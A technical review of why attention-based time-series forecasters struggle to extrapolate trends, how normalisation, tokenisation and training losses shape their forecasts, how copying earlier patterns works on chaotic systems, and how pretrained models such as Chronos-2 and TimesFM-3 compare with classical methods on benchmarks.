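When the values are vectors, by the same argument, the output lies within their convex hull, the smallest region that contains all of them and the line segment between any two of its points. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) pointed out this limit in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*.

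Suppose three tokens hold the readings 10, 12 and 14, and the value matrix leaves them unchanged. A softmax attention head can then produce numbers between 10 and 14, but not the next term, 16. Linear extrapolation gets 16 from 2 × 14 − 12, which puts weights of 0, −1 and 2 on the readings. A linear baseline can learn the negative weight, but softmax cannot produce it. Twitty, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Similarity* that a single head cannot reproduce a fixed weighting on every input if any weight is negative or the weights do not add up to one. A single head therefore cannot even compute the difference between the last two readings, which measures the slope, for every input.

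*Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem as one of regression. If queries and keys are suitably normalised, softmax attention estimates the value at a query by averaging the values at nearby keys. At the edge of the data, all the neighbours lie on one side, so the average falls short of a rising curve. For example, suppose the values at times 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 12 and 14, the query is time 4, and each weight is proportional to exp(−distance²/2). The weights are then 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81, and the estimate is 13.6. Fitting a straight line with the same weights gives exactly 16, which is equivalent to combining the three values with weights of −0.15, −0.70 and 1.85. The paper builds such a fit into the attention layer. Its theorem that the fit has lower error covers queries near the edge of the known range, but not forecasts, which lie beyond it.

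### How the rest of the network leaves the range

The value matrix can scale the output, but no fixed factor works for every series. Multiplying by 8/7 turns 14 into 16, but for the series 20, 22, 24 it turns 24 into 27.4, when the next value should be 26.

Two heads can continue any straight line if one attends to the latest reading, the other attends to the reading before it, and the matrix that joins their outputs multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1. With a residual connection, one head is enough. The head returns the plain average of the three readings, 12, and the residual connection keeps the latest reading, 14, for later layers, which can compute 2 × 14 − 12. With patches, a single token may hold all three readings, so the embedding can apply the weights 0, −1 and 2 before attention begins.

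Twitty and colleagues accept that deep networks with several heads can get around the limit, but argue that softmax makes such operations harder to learn from limited data. Richter and Wattenhofer found some support for this in synthetic tasks that required a network to locate a particular token. Every architecture they tried could learn the tasks, but those with softmax did so over a narrower range of settings.

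To remove the limit, Twitty and colleagues multiply the attention weights by a learned matrix that can have negative entries. They report better results when they add it to PatchTST and iTransformer, with the largest gains on tasks that reconstruct a series instead of forecasting it. The matrix is the same for every window, so it also gives the attention layer fixed weights like those of the linear baseline, which may explain some of the improvement.

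Stronger evidence that the constraint matters in trained networks comes from other kinds of regression. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, studied models that average a sample's embeddings with attention and turn the result into one number with a linear layer. They prove that attention can change the correlation between predictions and targets, compared with plain averaging, by at most

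2R / (S − R)

Here R measures how far a sample's embeddings lie from their mean, and S is the spread of the plain-average predictions across samples, with the linear layer's weights scaled to length one. If R is a tenth of S, the correlation can rise by at most 0.22.

Their remedy moves the output further from the mean μ of the embeddings hⱼ:

μ + γ Σⱼ aⱼ(hⱼ − μ), with γ ≥ 1

The mean of 10, 12 and 14 is 12. If nearly all the attention weight is on 14, the weighted average is about 2 above the mean, and stretching that deviation by γ = 2 gives about 16. Yan and colleagues added this stretching step to a transformer for tabular data, along with sharper attention weights and a modified loss. The MSE fell by 11% on a superconductivity dataset and by 5% on household energy use. Without the stretching step, it fell by 4% and 2%. Their other tests were on predicting the popularity of news articles,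 gene expression in tissue images and sentiment in videos. None of these tasks is forecasting. Also, unlike a linear layer applied to a single averaged vector, PatchTST's output layer can subtract one patch from another.

### What scaling preserves and loses

Most forecasting models transform the input window before the first layer, and this changes which values count as out of range. The table shows the model's input for a linear and an exponential series, followed by the correct next value on the same scale.

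| Preparation | 10, 12, 14 (next: 16) | 10, 20, 40 (next: 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Instance normalisation | −1, 0, 1 → 2 | −0.87, −0.22, 1.09 → 3.71 |
| Differences | 2, 2 → 2 | 10, 20 → 40 |
| Differences of logarithms | 0.18, 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.69, 0.69 → 0.69 |
| Division by the mean absolute value | 0.83, 1, 1.17 → 1.33 | 0.43, 0.86, 1.71 → 3.43 |

Instance normalisation turns every rising line of three values into −1, 0, 1. A network that has learned to predict 2 as the next value can therefore continue such a line at any level and slope. With exponential growth, the correct normalised value depends on the growth rate. It is 3.71 for a series that doubles at each step and 5.44 for one that triples. The difference between linear and exponential growth is larger in long windows. In a window of 208 values, the point 48 steps ahead lies 2.5 standard deviations above the window's mean for a line,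 but about 9 for growth of 2% per step. *NoRIN* (2026) points out that subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread cannot change the shape of a distribution, however well the model estimates them.

Differencing, a simple form of detrending, replaces each value with its change from the one before. In the linear series, both observed changes are 2 and the next is also 2, so even a bare attention head can predict it by averaging. Adding that change to the last value, 14, gives 16. In the exponential series, the changes double as the values do, but the changes in the logarithm are constant. However, differencing doubles the variance of independent measurement noise, and errors in the predicted changes accumulate when the model adds them up over a long horizon.

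The benefit of instance normalisation varies greatly between datasets. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained PatchTST with different kinds of scaling and tested it on dates and users absent from the training data. The table gives the MSE, which is comparable only within a row. The lookback and horizon are both 504 steps, or 100 for the synthetic data.

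| Dataset | No scaling | One mean and spread for all training data | Instance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 60.82 | 23.04 | 0.87 |
| Solar | 2.52 | 3.59 | 2.06 |
| Traffic | 17.87 | 6.99 | 8.26 |
| Synthetic | 3,300,000 | 11,000 | 4.30 |

The large improvement on Electricity probably comes more from differences in scale between customers than from trends. On Traffic, where the training and test data already resemble each other, instance normalisation raises the error by 18%. The error also depends on whether the training loss is computed before or after the original scale is restored. On Electricity, Berthelier and colleagues found an error of 0.87 when they computed the loss before restoring the scale and 1.23 when they computed it after.

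Instance normalisation also discards the level of the series, which can help to predict the future. A reservoir that is 20%, 21% and 22% full can keep filling for a long time, while one at 97%, 98% and 99% must soon stop, but normalisation turns both windows into −1, 0, 1. The method can also fail badly. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) reports that DLinear with instance normalisation had an MSE of 104 on Electricity at a horizon of 96 steps, and attributes this to abrupt changes and extreme values that distort the window's statistics. PatchTST uses the same normalisation and does well on this dataset, so the failure is not general.

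### Rounding values to a fixed vocabulary

The original version of Chronos, a pretrained forecaster from Amazon (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024), divides each series by the mean absolute value of its window and rounds the result to one of 4,094 evenly spaced values between −15 and 15. Each of these values is a token, like a word in a language model. The model predicts a probability for every possible next token, samples one and repeats.

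Forecasts cannot exceed 15s, because no token represents a higher value. For the window 10, 12, 14, s is 12 and the limit is 180, which the linear trend reaches after 83 steps. For 10, 20, 40, the limit is 350, and the series passes it at the fourth step if it keeps doubling. A series of zeros with a spike of height 1 every 20 steps has s = 0.05, which gives a limit of 0.75, so the model cannot reproduce the spikes in its input.

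Rounding also loses detail when a series varies little around a high level. Neighbouring tokens are 30s/4,093 apart. For a sine wave that moves between 49 and 51, this spacing is 0.37, so only five or six tokens cover its entire range.

Ansari and colleagues found that Chronos continued a linear trend accurately but struggled with an exponential one. They suspect that the training data contained too few exponential trends, and suggest taking logarithms of the series first. Chronos also underestimated trends when given a short history. On a monthly record of airline passengers, its 24-month forecast levelled off when it received 120 months of history, but followed the trend more closely with 144.

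### SimpleTimeBench

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested later pretrained forecasters on series with a known correct forecast. Their benchmark, SimpleTimeBench, contains 28 artificial processes in five groups:

- four deterministic patterns, such as lines and exponentials
- six periodic signals
- three waves whose frequency or amplitude changes
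- nine kinds of independent noise
- six kinds of correlated random series, including random walks

By default, each process supplies 1,024 series, and the models predict 48 steps from 208.

The benchmark measures how forecasts go wrong as well as by how much. In the following definitions, y is the true value, ŷ the forecast and ȳ the mean of the known history:

- The mean bias ratio is the share of steps at which y − ȳ and y − ŷ have the same sign. It is 0.5 when a forecast is too high as often as too low, and higher when its errors tend towards the historical mean.
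- The mean attraction ratio is the average of |y − ȳ| divided by the average of |ŷ − ȳ|. Above 1, the forecast stays too close to the mean.
- The path volatility ratio is the average change from step to step in the true series divided by that in the forecast. Above 1, the forecast moves too little.
- The relative MAE divides the model's mean absolute error by that of a simple forecast, either the historical mean or the last value.

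Ghoroghchian and colleagues report these averages for trends and periodic signals:

| Measure | Ideal | Chronos-2 | Toto | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias ratio | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Path volatility ratio | 1 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.20 |

All three models lean towards the mean and dampen movement, but the averages hide large differences between processes. On linear trends, Chronos-2 has a mean bias ratio of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, because its forecasts are almost always too close to the mean. They are only slightly too close, however, and its error is just 1% of the error from predicting the historical mean. Its path volatility ratio of 1.90 is also its score on exponentials alone, while on sawtooth waves it scores 1.00. For a series that only rises, 1.90 means that the forecast rises about half as fast as it should. Even so, its error on exponentials is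 63% lower than the error from repeating the last value. On chirps, which are waves whose frequency keeps changing, Chronos-2 does slightly worse than predicting the mean.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues then trained Chronos-2 further on 100,000 exponential series. This improved its percentage error, mean attraction ratio and path volatility ratio on exponentials by more than 50%. The architecture and normalisation stayed the same, so neither can have prevented the original model from forecasting these series better. The mix of pretraining data is a more likely cause. However, the test series came from the same process as the new training series, so the experiment does not establish that the model learned a rule that extends to faster growth than in its training data.

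Training on all the processes together helped much less, improving the percentage error by 4% to 7% and the relative MAE by less than 2%. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot hold so many patterns at once, but their evidence for this is weak. Fifteen of the 28 processes are noise or random movements, and more training can do very little to improve forecasts of these series from their own past. These series may also dominate the training loss, because their errors stay large whatever the model learns. Training models of several sizes on the same mixture would test the capacity explanation.

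### When another series already contains the answer

A model does not need to extrapolate if a related series already contains the future values. SimpleTimeBench tests this case with a leading covariate, a second series that is a copy of the target running 48 steps ahead. Its last 48 known values are therefore the values to be forecast.

Chronos-2 made almost no use of them. On random walks, its error relative to repeating the last value fell only from 1.02 to 0.98, although copying would have brought it close to zero. Moirai's relative error rose from 1.07 to 5.06. Toto's rose by about as much, and on piecewise constant series the two models had identical relative errors of 2.25. Such close agreement between different models suggests a shared fault in the test set-up, so these two results are poor evidence about the models.

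Chronos-2 can use a second series in principle. It reproduced the target's future values almost perfectly when Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied them as a known future covariate. It has difficulty finding the time shift between the covariate and the target. Further training on noise and random series with leading covariates reduced the relative MAE by 24%, and the researchers expect longer training to reduce it more.

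They also compared Chronos-2 with DLinear on two real records. The first was from the Delaware River, where the flow at one gauge leads the flow at another, 100 miles away, by about 14 hours. The second was NVIDIA's share price, for which they used an artificial covariate, the price 16 days later. The table gives the MASE.

| Dataset | Model | Without covariate | With covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
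| Delaware River | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| Delaware River | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| NVIDIA | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 |
| NVIDIA | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 |

DLinear had an advantage because it trained on each record and could store the lag in its fixed weights, whereas Chronos-2 had to infer the lag from the window alone. Content-dependent attention should suit that task, so the small gains are still disappointing.

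### When underestimating a trend helps

*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) measures how closely forecasts follow a known slope in artificial series that combine a trend, a seasonal cycle and noise. It divides the slope of each 24-step forecast by the true slope, so 1 is correct and 0 is a flat line. It compares Chronos-Bolt, a faster, patch-based successor to Chronos, with two classical methods, ETS (an exponential smoothing model with an additive trend) and Theta (which continues only part of the trend).

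| True trend | ETS | Theta | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Rising, then levelling off | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| Exponential | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Chronos-Bolt underestimates all three slopes, and the exponential one most. Yet it did best on average over 36 real series from 19 datasets. Cherif splits these series by trend strength, which is

max(0, 1 − Var(R)/Var(T + R))

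where T is the trend and R is what remains after removing trend and seasonality. In the half with weaker trends, Chronos-Bolt had a MASE of 0.98 and ETS 1.67. In the half with stronger trends the figures were 1.39 and 1.64, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Cherif concludes that Chronos-Bolt wins because it does not continue slopes that will not last, and recommends classical methods for series with strong trends.

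The data do not fully support the recommendation. Chronos-Bolt still had the lower average error on strong trends, and a test on 18 series can easily miss a real difference. Much of the gap on weak trends comes from two datasets on which ETS had very large errors (5.7 and 6.9), although Chronos-Bolt also did better on five of the other six. The study tested only small versions of Chronos and Chronos-Bolt.

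A slope ratio below 1 is not necessarily a defect. If half of all rising series continue at the same slope and half level off, and nothing in the window distinguishes them, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error rises at half the slope. If 60% level off instead, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is flat. A model trained on such a mixture should therefore underestimate the trends that continue, whether or not it uses attention.

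### Effects of the loss, the embedding and the patch length

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of caution to the training loss. It compares Chronos, which learns probabilities for tokens, with Chronos-Bolt, which learns quantiles, and Google's TimesFM, which minimises squared error. All three gave similar forecasts for a series that switched regularly between 0 and 1. When the switches were random, TimesFM's forecasts moved towards the mean of 0.5 and Chronos-Bolt's towards the median, while Chronos tended to predict 0 or 1. The models also differ in other ways, but the result matches what each loss rewards. Chronos also underestimated trends when the window was short, so a token-based loss does not guarantee steeper trends.

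The embedding affects how a model responds to unusually large values. Chronos-Bolt computes its token vectors with a continuous function that turns large inputs into long vectors. Chronos learns a separate vector for each token, so a vector's length has no built-in connection to the size of the value it represents. When Yu and colleagues inserted outliers into a sine wave, Chronos-Bolt's forecasts got worse as the outliers grew, because the outliers' long vectors dominated the input. Chronos was more accurate on average while the outliers were few and small, but its errors varied more because it sometimes predicted an outlier.

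Patch length also affects accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained a version of Chronos-Bolt with patches of one value and compared it with the usual version, which uses patches of 16. The one-value version was more accurate on the clean wave and captured fast oscillations that the 16-value version missed. With many outliers, the 16-value version did better because its longer patches smoothed out the isolated jumps.

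## Forecasting by copying earlier patterns

Staying within the range of past values does not hurt a forecast if the series keeps repeating earlier patterns. The model only has to find the right earlier stretch and copy what came next. That stretch may lie at a different distance in every window, so copying is the clearest case in which attention can use the distant past and fixed weights cannot.

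### Induction heads

Language models copy earlier patterns with induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. For any tokens A and B, if B followed A earlier in the sequence, the head attends to that B when A appears again and makes the model more likely to predict B.

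The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each token. The second can then attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copy the attended token to the output.

In the series 2, 5, 3, 5, 8, 2, 5, 3, 5, 8, 2, 5, the last value is 5, so the second head attends to earlier values preceded by 5. These are 3, 8, 3 and 8, and their average, 5.5, is wrong because only 3 or 8 ever follows a 5. Matching the last two values fixes this, because the pair (2, 5) occurred twice before and 3 followed both times. After adding this 3 to the window, the model matches (5, 3) and predicts 5, then 8, then 2, continuing the cycle.

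Real measurements rarely repeat exactly, so a forecaster needs approximate matches. Suppose it averages the values that followed each earlier pair, weighting them by exp(−distance²/2), where distance is measured between that pair and the latest one. The forecast is then 4.9 instead of 3, because (3, 5) is close enough to (2, 5) to get 61% as much weight, and it was followed by an 8. Multiplying every score, −distance²/2, by ten brings the forecast to 3.0, while equal weights give 4.6, the mean of one cycle. Copying therefore requires attention to concentrate its weight on the best match.

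Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced how much earlier text improved predictions. For large models, the evidence that these heads account for most of that improvement is only correlational.

### Context parroting on 135 chaotic systems

In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024), Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos often copies from its lookback window. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned this behaviour into a forecasting method without trained parameters:

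1. Take the last D values of the window.
2. Find the earlier stretch of D values with the smallest Euclidean distance to them, leaving out stretches that end within the last D steps.
3. Copy everything between the end of that stretch and the end of the window, and repeat the copy until it fills the horizon.

In the example with D = 2, the most recent match ends at the seventh value, so the method repeats 3, 5, 8, 2, 5. It searches only once, whereas an induction head searches again at every step.

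Zhang and Gilpin tested the method on chaotic systems, which are deterministic but magnify small differences exponentially. An error grows on average by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each Lyapunov time, 1/λ, where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. The benchmark has 135 simulated systems with three to six variables each. They are sampled at 30 points per Lyapunov time, so a 512-point lookback window covers about 17 Lyapunov times and the 300-point horizon covers ten. Each model forecast every variable separately, from 20 random starting points per system.

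Plain copying beat five pretrained transformers (Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE and Moirai-2.0) and DynaMix, a recurrent network pretrained on chaotic systems. It had the lowest pointwise error and best reproduced the attractor, the set of states that a system keeps visiting. The study measures attractor accuracy with a divergence that is zero when the forecast visits the same states as often as the true series does. Additional tests give figures for four of the transformers:

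| Method | Training loss | Lyapunov times before the forecast fails | MAE at one Lyapunov time | Attractor divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | None | 2.15 | 0.233 | 0.122 |
| Chronos | Cross-entropy | 1.68 | 0.297 | 0.173 |
| TimesFM | Squared error | 1.07 | 0.440 | 0.345 |
| Time-MoE | Squared error | 0.92 | 0.377 | 0.354 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Quantile loss | 0.79 | 0.491 | 0.346 |

The study's main error measure, a symmetric percentage error, penalizes flat forecasts heavily. The series have mean zero, and a forecast of exactly zero gets the worst possible score of 200 whatever the true values are. But copying also does best on MAE, so the result does not depend on this measure. The study forecast one variable at a time, which may have put DynaMix at a disadvantage because that model can use all variables together.

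Copying also did well on four more complex systems, two of them measured in the real world. On recordings from 28 coupled electronic circuits, its MAE over 50 steps was 0.083, compared with 0.111 for Chronos, the next best. On simulated turbulence, Moirai-2.0 was slightly better, at 0.382 compared with 0.403 for copying.

These results suggest that the pretrained transformers did not use all the useful information in the window. A nearest-neighbour search did better with about a millionth of the computation Chronos used, so the results do not show that attention is necessary. Zhang and Gilpin inferred the copying from Chronos's forecasts and did not locate induction heads inside the model.

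### Squared error and collapse to the mean

TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt often flattened the oscillations and soon predicted values near the mean. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this collapse in TimesFM and Time-MoE to squared-error training. Squared error is minimized by forecasting the mean of the possible futures, so if a wave is equally likely to be at +1 or −1, the best forecast is 0. Chronos is trained with cross-entropy, which is minimized by predicting the correct probability for each token. A sample from those probabilities is either +1 or −1, so the forecast keeps oscillating.

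The explanation fits the results of Yu and colleagues on random switches, but it accounts for only part of the failure. At one Lyapunov time, copying was still much more accurate than the flattened forecasts, so the window contained enough information to tell the possible futures apart. The loss explains why a model predicts the mean of these futures when it cannot tell them apart, but the model's failure to distinguish them remains unexplained. Much further ahead, a flat forecast is better by squared error, because a copied pattern unrelated to the true series has an expected squared error of twice the variance, while the mean has an expected squared error equal to the variance.

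In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) trained DynaMix with squared error, yet its forecasts keep oscillating, so squared error alone does not cause the collapse. During training, the network runs on its own predictions for a while before the true values reset it, so the loss covers long stretches of these predictions. Replacing this procedure with ordinary training made the long-term forecasts worse.

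Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, isolated the effect of the training goal with a much simpler forecaster, DynaBase:

zₜ₊₁ = c′ + α(zₜ − c)

Here zₜ is the current state, c is the nearest state in the window and c′ is the state that followed c. With α = 0, the formula simply copies c′. If the current value is 5.2 and the nearest earlier value, 5.0, was followed by 3.0, copying predicts 3.0, while α = 1.01 gives 3.202. An α above 1 makes small differences grow, as they do in chaotic systems.

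On 54 chaotic systems, the α that minimised one-step squared error was mostly below 1, which pulls forecasts towards the recorded path. When α was chosen to reproduce the attractor, its median was about 1.01. The training goal therefore changed the long-term behaviour even with the same formula, although here minimising squared error pushed forecasts towards repetition rather than a flat line.

### Why longer windows help, and how much

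A longer window contains more earlier states, so the closest one tends to be nearer to the present state. If L points are spread along a line, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as 1/L. On a surface it shrinks as 1/√L. A chaotic attractor usually has a fractal dimension d, which need not be a whole number, and the distance shrinks as

L^(−1/d)

Zhang and Gilpin found that the one-step error of copying is, on average, proportional to the distance between the matched stretches, so it falls at the same rate as that distance. With d = 2, making the window four times as long halves the error. Across systems, the measured rates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with 1/d.

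The same formula limits how far ahead copying can work. To stay accurate for one more Lyapunov time, a forecast must start from a match 2.72 times as close, which requires a window about e^d times as long, or 7.4 times for d = 2 and 20 times for d = 3. Even a very good match therefore extends the accurate forecast only a little, because small errors grow. In recursive forecasts of stable linear processes, by contrast, early errors eventually fade.

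With short windows, Chronos beat copying. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos can also continue a local trend when the window contains no good match. Copying continued to improve as the window grew beyond 512 points, but Chronos did not, because 512 points is its maximum input.

### Cycles, drift and new regimes

Copying always ends in a cycle, as Hemmer and colleagues prove for DynaBase with α = 0, but a chaotic series never repeats exactly. For the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable chaotic model, Hemmer and Durstewitz estimated a Lyapunov exponent of 0.02 from Chronos's forecasts and 0.96 from DynaMix's, compared with a true value of 0.87.

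Zhang and Gilpin reply that a long enough copied stretch still has nearly the right statistics, including its estimated Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small errors grow. They tested this with forecasts of 9,488 steps from a 512-point window. Across systems, the fractal dimensions of the copied forecasts, which describe their geometry, had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ones, compared with 0.52 for DynaMix. DynaMix did better on Lyapunov exponents, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34 for copying.

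Drift is a more basic problem. If the earlier series rises by 1 in each cycle, it becomes 2, 5, 3, 5, 8, 3, 6, 4, 6, 9, 4, 7. The next value should be 5. The closest earlier pair to (4, 7) is (4, 6), so copying predicts 9. Even the pair from the correct place in the cycle, (3, 6), would give 4. Copying differences between neighbouring values works here. The last two differences, −5 and +3, also occurred earlier and were followed by −2, so the forecast is 7 − 2 = 5. But differencing removes only steady drift and cannot supply a pattern missing from the window.

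Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, tested whether transformers can predict a new regime by means other than copying earlier patterns. They trained each model on a system at three settings of a control parameter at which the system keeps oscillating, and gave the model the parameter as an input. They then raised the parameter past the point where the oscillations die out. In a simulated food chain, for example, the predators go extinct once the parameter exceeds 0.99976.

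The comparison model was a reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random connections and a trained linear output. It predicted collapse in every run on three systems. Zhai and colleagues write that the transformers never predicted collapse, but their table lists predicted collapses in 38% of runs for the food chain, 0.1% for a power system and none for a laser model. On the food chain, the transformers placed the critical value at 1.15 on average, far too high. Training on 21 to 31 parameter values instead of three did not help. The researchers tuned the reservoir computer separately for each system but used one transformer configuration for all three, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

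### Panda and newer pretrained models

The transformers in the copying study date from 2025 or earlier, and none was designed for dynamical systems. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) built *Panda* for such systems by extending PatchTST with attention between variables. They trained it on data from 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, which they created by altering and coupling 129 known ones. On 9,300 new systems, Panda had lower short-range errors than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix.

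Lai and colleagues also trained Chronos further on the same data, which helps separate the effect of the data from that of the model. The table gives the divergence between the true and predicted attractors, where lower is better.

| Forecast length | Panda | Chronos, further trained | Chronos, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 steps | 3.93 | 4.72 | 5.99 |
| 1,024 steps | 4.72 | 5.09 | 6.19 |
| 2,048 steps | 5.63 | 5.62 | 6.51 |
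| 3,584 steps | 6.39 | 6.05 | 6.94 |

At 512 steps, the extra training closes about three-fifths of the gap between the original Chronos and Panda. With the total number of training points held constant, Panda's errors on new systems fell as the number of different training systems rose. At long horizons, the further-trained Chronos overtakes Panda, whose forecasts eventually return to the mean while Chronos continues to copy earlier patterns. Lai and colleagues also attribute this difference to the training loss.

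Chronos-2 accepts longer windows and several variables, but its long forecasts still have problems. Hemmer and Durstewitz compared it with Panda and DynaMix on 54 chaotic systems, using 2,000-point windows. DynaMix reproduced the long-term behaviour best. It also matched the strongest transformers at forecasting ten steps ahead, although Panda had trained on variants of the test systems.

The newest comparison adds TimesFM-3. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems*, gave each model the future values of related variables, such as the load on the power grid when forecasting electricity prices. The results depend strongly on the measure:

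| Model | Electricity prices, MASE | Human motion, MASE | Human motion, attractor divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.1 | 24.4 | 2.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 7.2 |
| DynaBase | 2.8 | 30.2 | 0.2 |

TimesFM-3 has the lowest pointwise error on both datasets, but DynaBase reproduces the range of movements much better. When the researchers converted the forecasts back into body positions, the figure forecast by Chronos-2 eventually froze in one pose, while the one forecast by DynaBase kept running or jumping. In a simulated system that a known input drives between regular cycles and chaos, DynaBase followed the changes and TimesFM-3 did not. The averages cover only three windows per dataset, and the team that ran the tests also developed DynaBase. The team did not test plain copying, so we don't know whether TimesFM-3 would beat copying on the 135 chaotic systems.

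## Pretrained transformers: where the gains appear and where they stop

Unlike a method that can only copy patterns from the lookback window, a pretrained forecaster can also use what it learned from millions of other series, which should help most when the window is short. The evidence from 2026 broadly fits this. Pretrained transformers have their clearest advantage over classical methods when histories are short, and they lose much of it when there is enough data to estimate a classical model or when the horizon is long.

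### How TimesFM-3 works

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. In *TimesFM-3*, Jain and Sen (2026) describe a transformer with 330 million parameters, pretrained on more than a trillion time points from real and artificial series. The model cuts each series into patches of 32 steps, and each patch becomes a token. Ebrahim and colleagues report, from the published model files and documentation, that it has 20 layers with 16 heads each and accepts up to 15,360 past values, or 480 patches. If a series has a strong trend, the model subtracts a straight line before normalising, so the attention layers don't have to extrapolate that line. It normalises all other series directly.

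The layers alternate between attention over time and attention over variables. In a time layer, each patch attends to itself and to earlier patches of the same series. In a variable layer, it attends to the patches of all series at the same position in time. With ten series of 480 patches each, a head computes 10 × 480², or about 2.3 million, scores before masking in a time layer, and 480 × 10², or 48,000, in a variable layer. Full attention across all 4,800 patches would require about 23 million. An early patch of one series can still influence a later patch of another through a time layer followed by a variable layer.

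Earlier versions of TimesFM took only one series as input and forecast it recursively, patch by patch. TimesFM-3 appends placeholder tokens for the whole horizon and fills them all in one pass. It learns to do this through contiguous patch masking, which hides blocks of neighbouring patches during training for the model to predict. For each future step it returns nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%.

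The model also accepts covariates with known future values, such as a promotion calendar. Each token for these covariates contains upcoming patches as well as the current one. In an illustrative example by Jain and Sen, forecast ice cream sales rise by about 20% on days with planned promotions.

### Standings on public benchmarks

Jain and Sen report that, at its release, TimesFM-3 had the best average rank of all pretrained models, for both point and probabilistic forecasts, on GIFT-Eval (97 test cases), TIME (98 test cases), and fev-bench, which includes tasks with covariates. Its competitors included the Toto 2.0 family and Chronos-2, a 120-million-parameter transformer that also reads patches and forecasts the horizon in one pass. TimesFM-3 matched or beat its competitors even when it forecast each series separately.

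Average ranks do not show how large the differences between models are, and the differences among leading models are small. On TIME, Wen and colleagues list a MASE of 0.660 for Chronos-2, 0.667 for TimesFM-2.5 and 0.696 for the first Toto, all relative to the seasonal naive forecast. All three have at least 30% less error than that forecast, and the first Toto's error is only about 5% higher than that of Chronos-2.

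An outside test supports TimesFM-3's high ranking. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, altered real windows from GIFT-Eval and fev-bench by strengthening one of eight features at a time, such as the trend or the link to a covariate. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate on at least five features in every group of tests. On short horizons, its average MASE was 1.29, the same as Toto 2.0's and slightly below Chronos-2's 1.31.

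The test also measures how well a forecast follows the alteration. If Δy is the change in the true future values and Δŷ the change in the forecast, the score is

√(Σ(Δŷ − Δy)² / Σ(Δy)²)

A perfect response scores 0, and a forecast that does not change scores 1. If the true values rise by 10 at every step and the forecast rises by 4, the score is 0.6. On short horizons, TimesFM-3 had the best average score of seven pretrained models, at 0.63. But when the researchers made a linear trend steeper, a straight-line forecast responded better than any pretrained model. This change favours a straight line by design, but the result is also consistent with the pull towards the mean in SimpleTimeBench.

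Toto 2.0's average rank for accuracy over the eight features worsened from 2.1 on short horizons to 5.4 on long ones. The effect of the horizon on PatchTST-FM, the pretrained model by Wen and colleagues, depends on the error measure. The table gives its errors on GIFT-Eval as a share of the seasonal naive forecast's error.

| Horizon | Test cases | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 55 | 0.699 | 0.509 |
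| Medium | 21 | 0.735 | 0.467 |
| Long | 21 | 0.756 | 0.455 |

The lead over seasonal naive shrinks from 30% to 24% for point forecasts but grows from 49% to about 55% for probabilistic ones. Only 21 of the 55 datasets have medium and long cases, so differences between datasets may explain part of both changes.

### Nine processes with known rules

Contamination makes benchmark scores hard to interpret, so Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 7,200 newly simulated series. These come from nine processes, including an AR(1) process, a sudden jump in level, growth that levels off, and demand that is zero in most periods. Each method predicts the next 12 values from a history of 24, 48, 96 or 200. The researchers settled on the main comparison before producing any forecasts.

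The classical methods include automatic ARIMA, which extends the AR(p) process with differencing and past shocks and chooses the number of terms automatically. For each of the 36 combinations of process and length, the researchers divided each method's mean MASE by the lowest mean MASE among the methods.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-cycle histories |
|---|---|---|---|
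| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 combinations, and a classical method did in the other 20. TimesFM-3's main strength is that it never failed badly, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the lowest error in one or more combinations.

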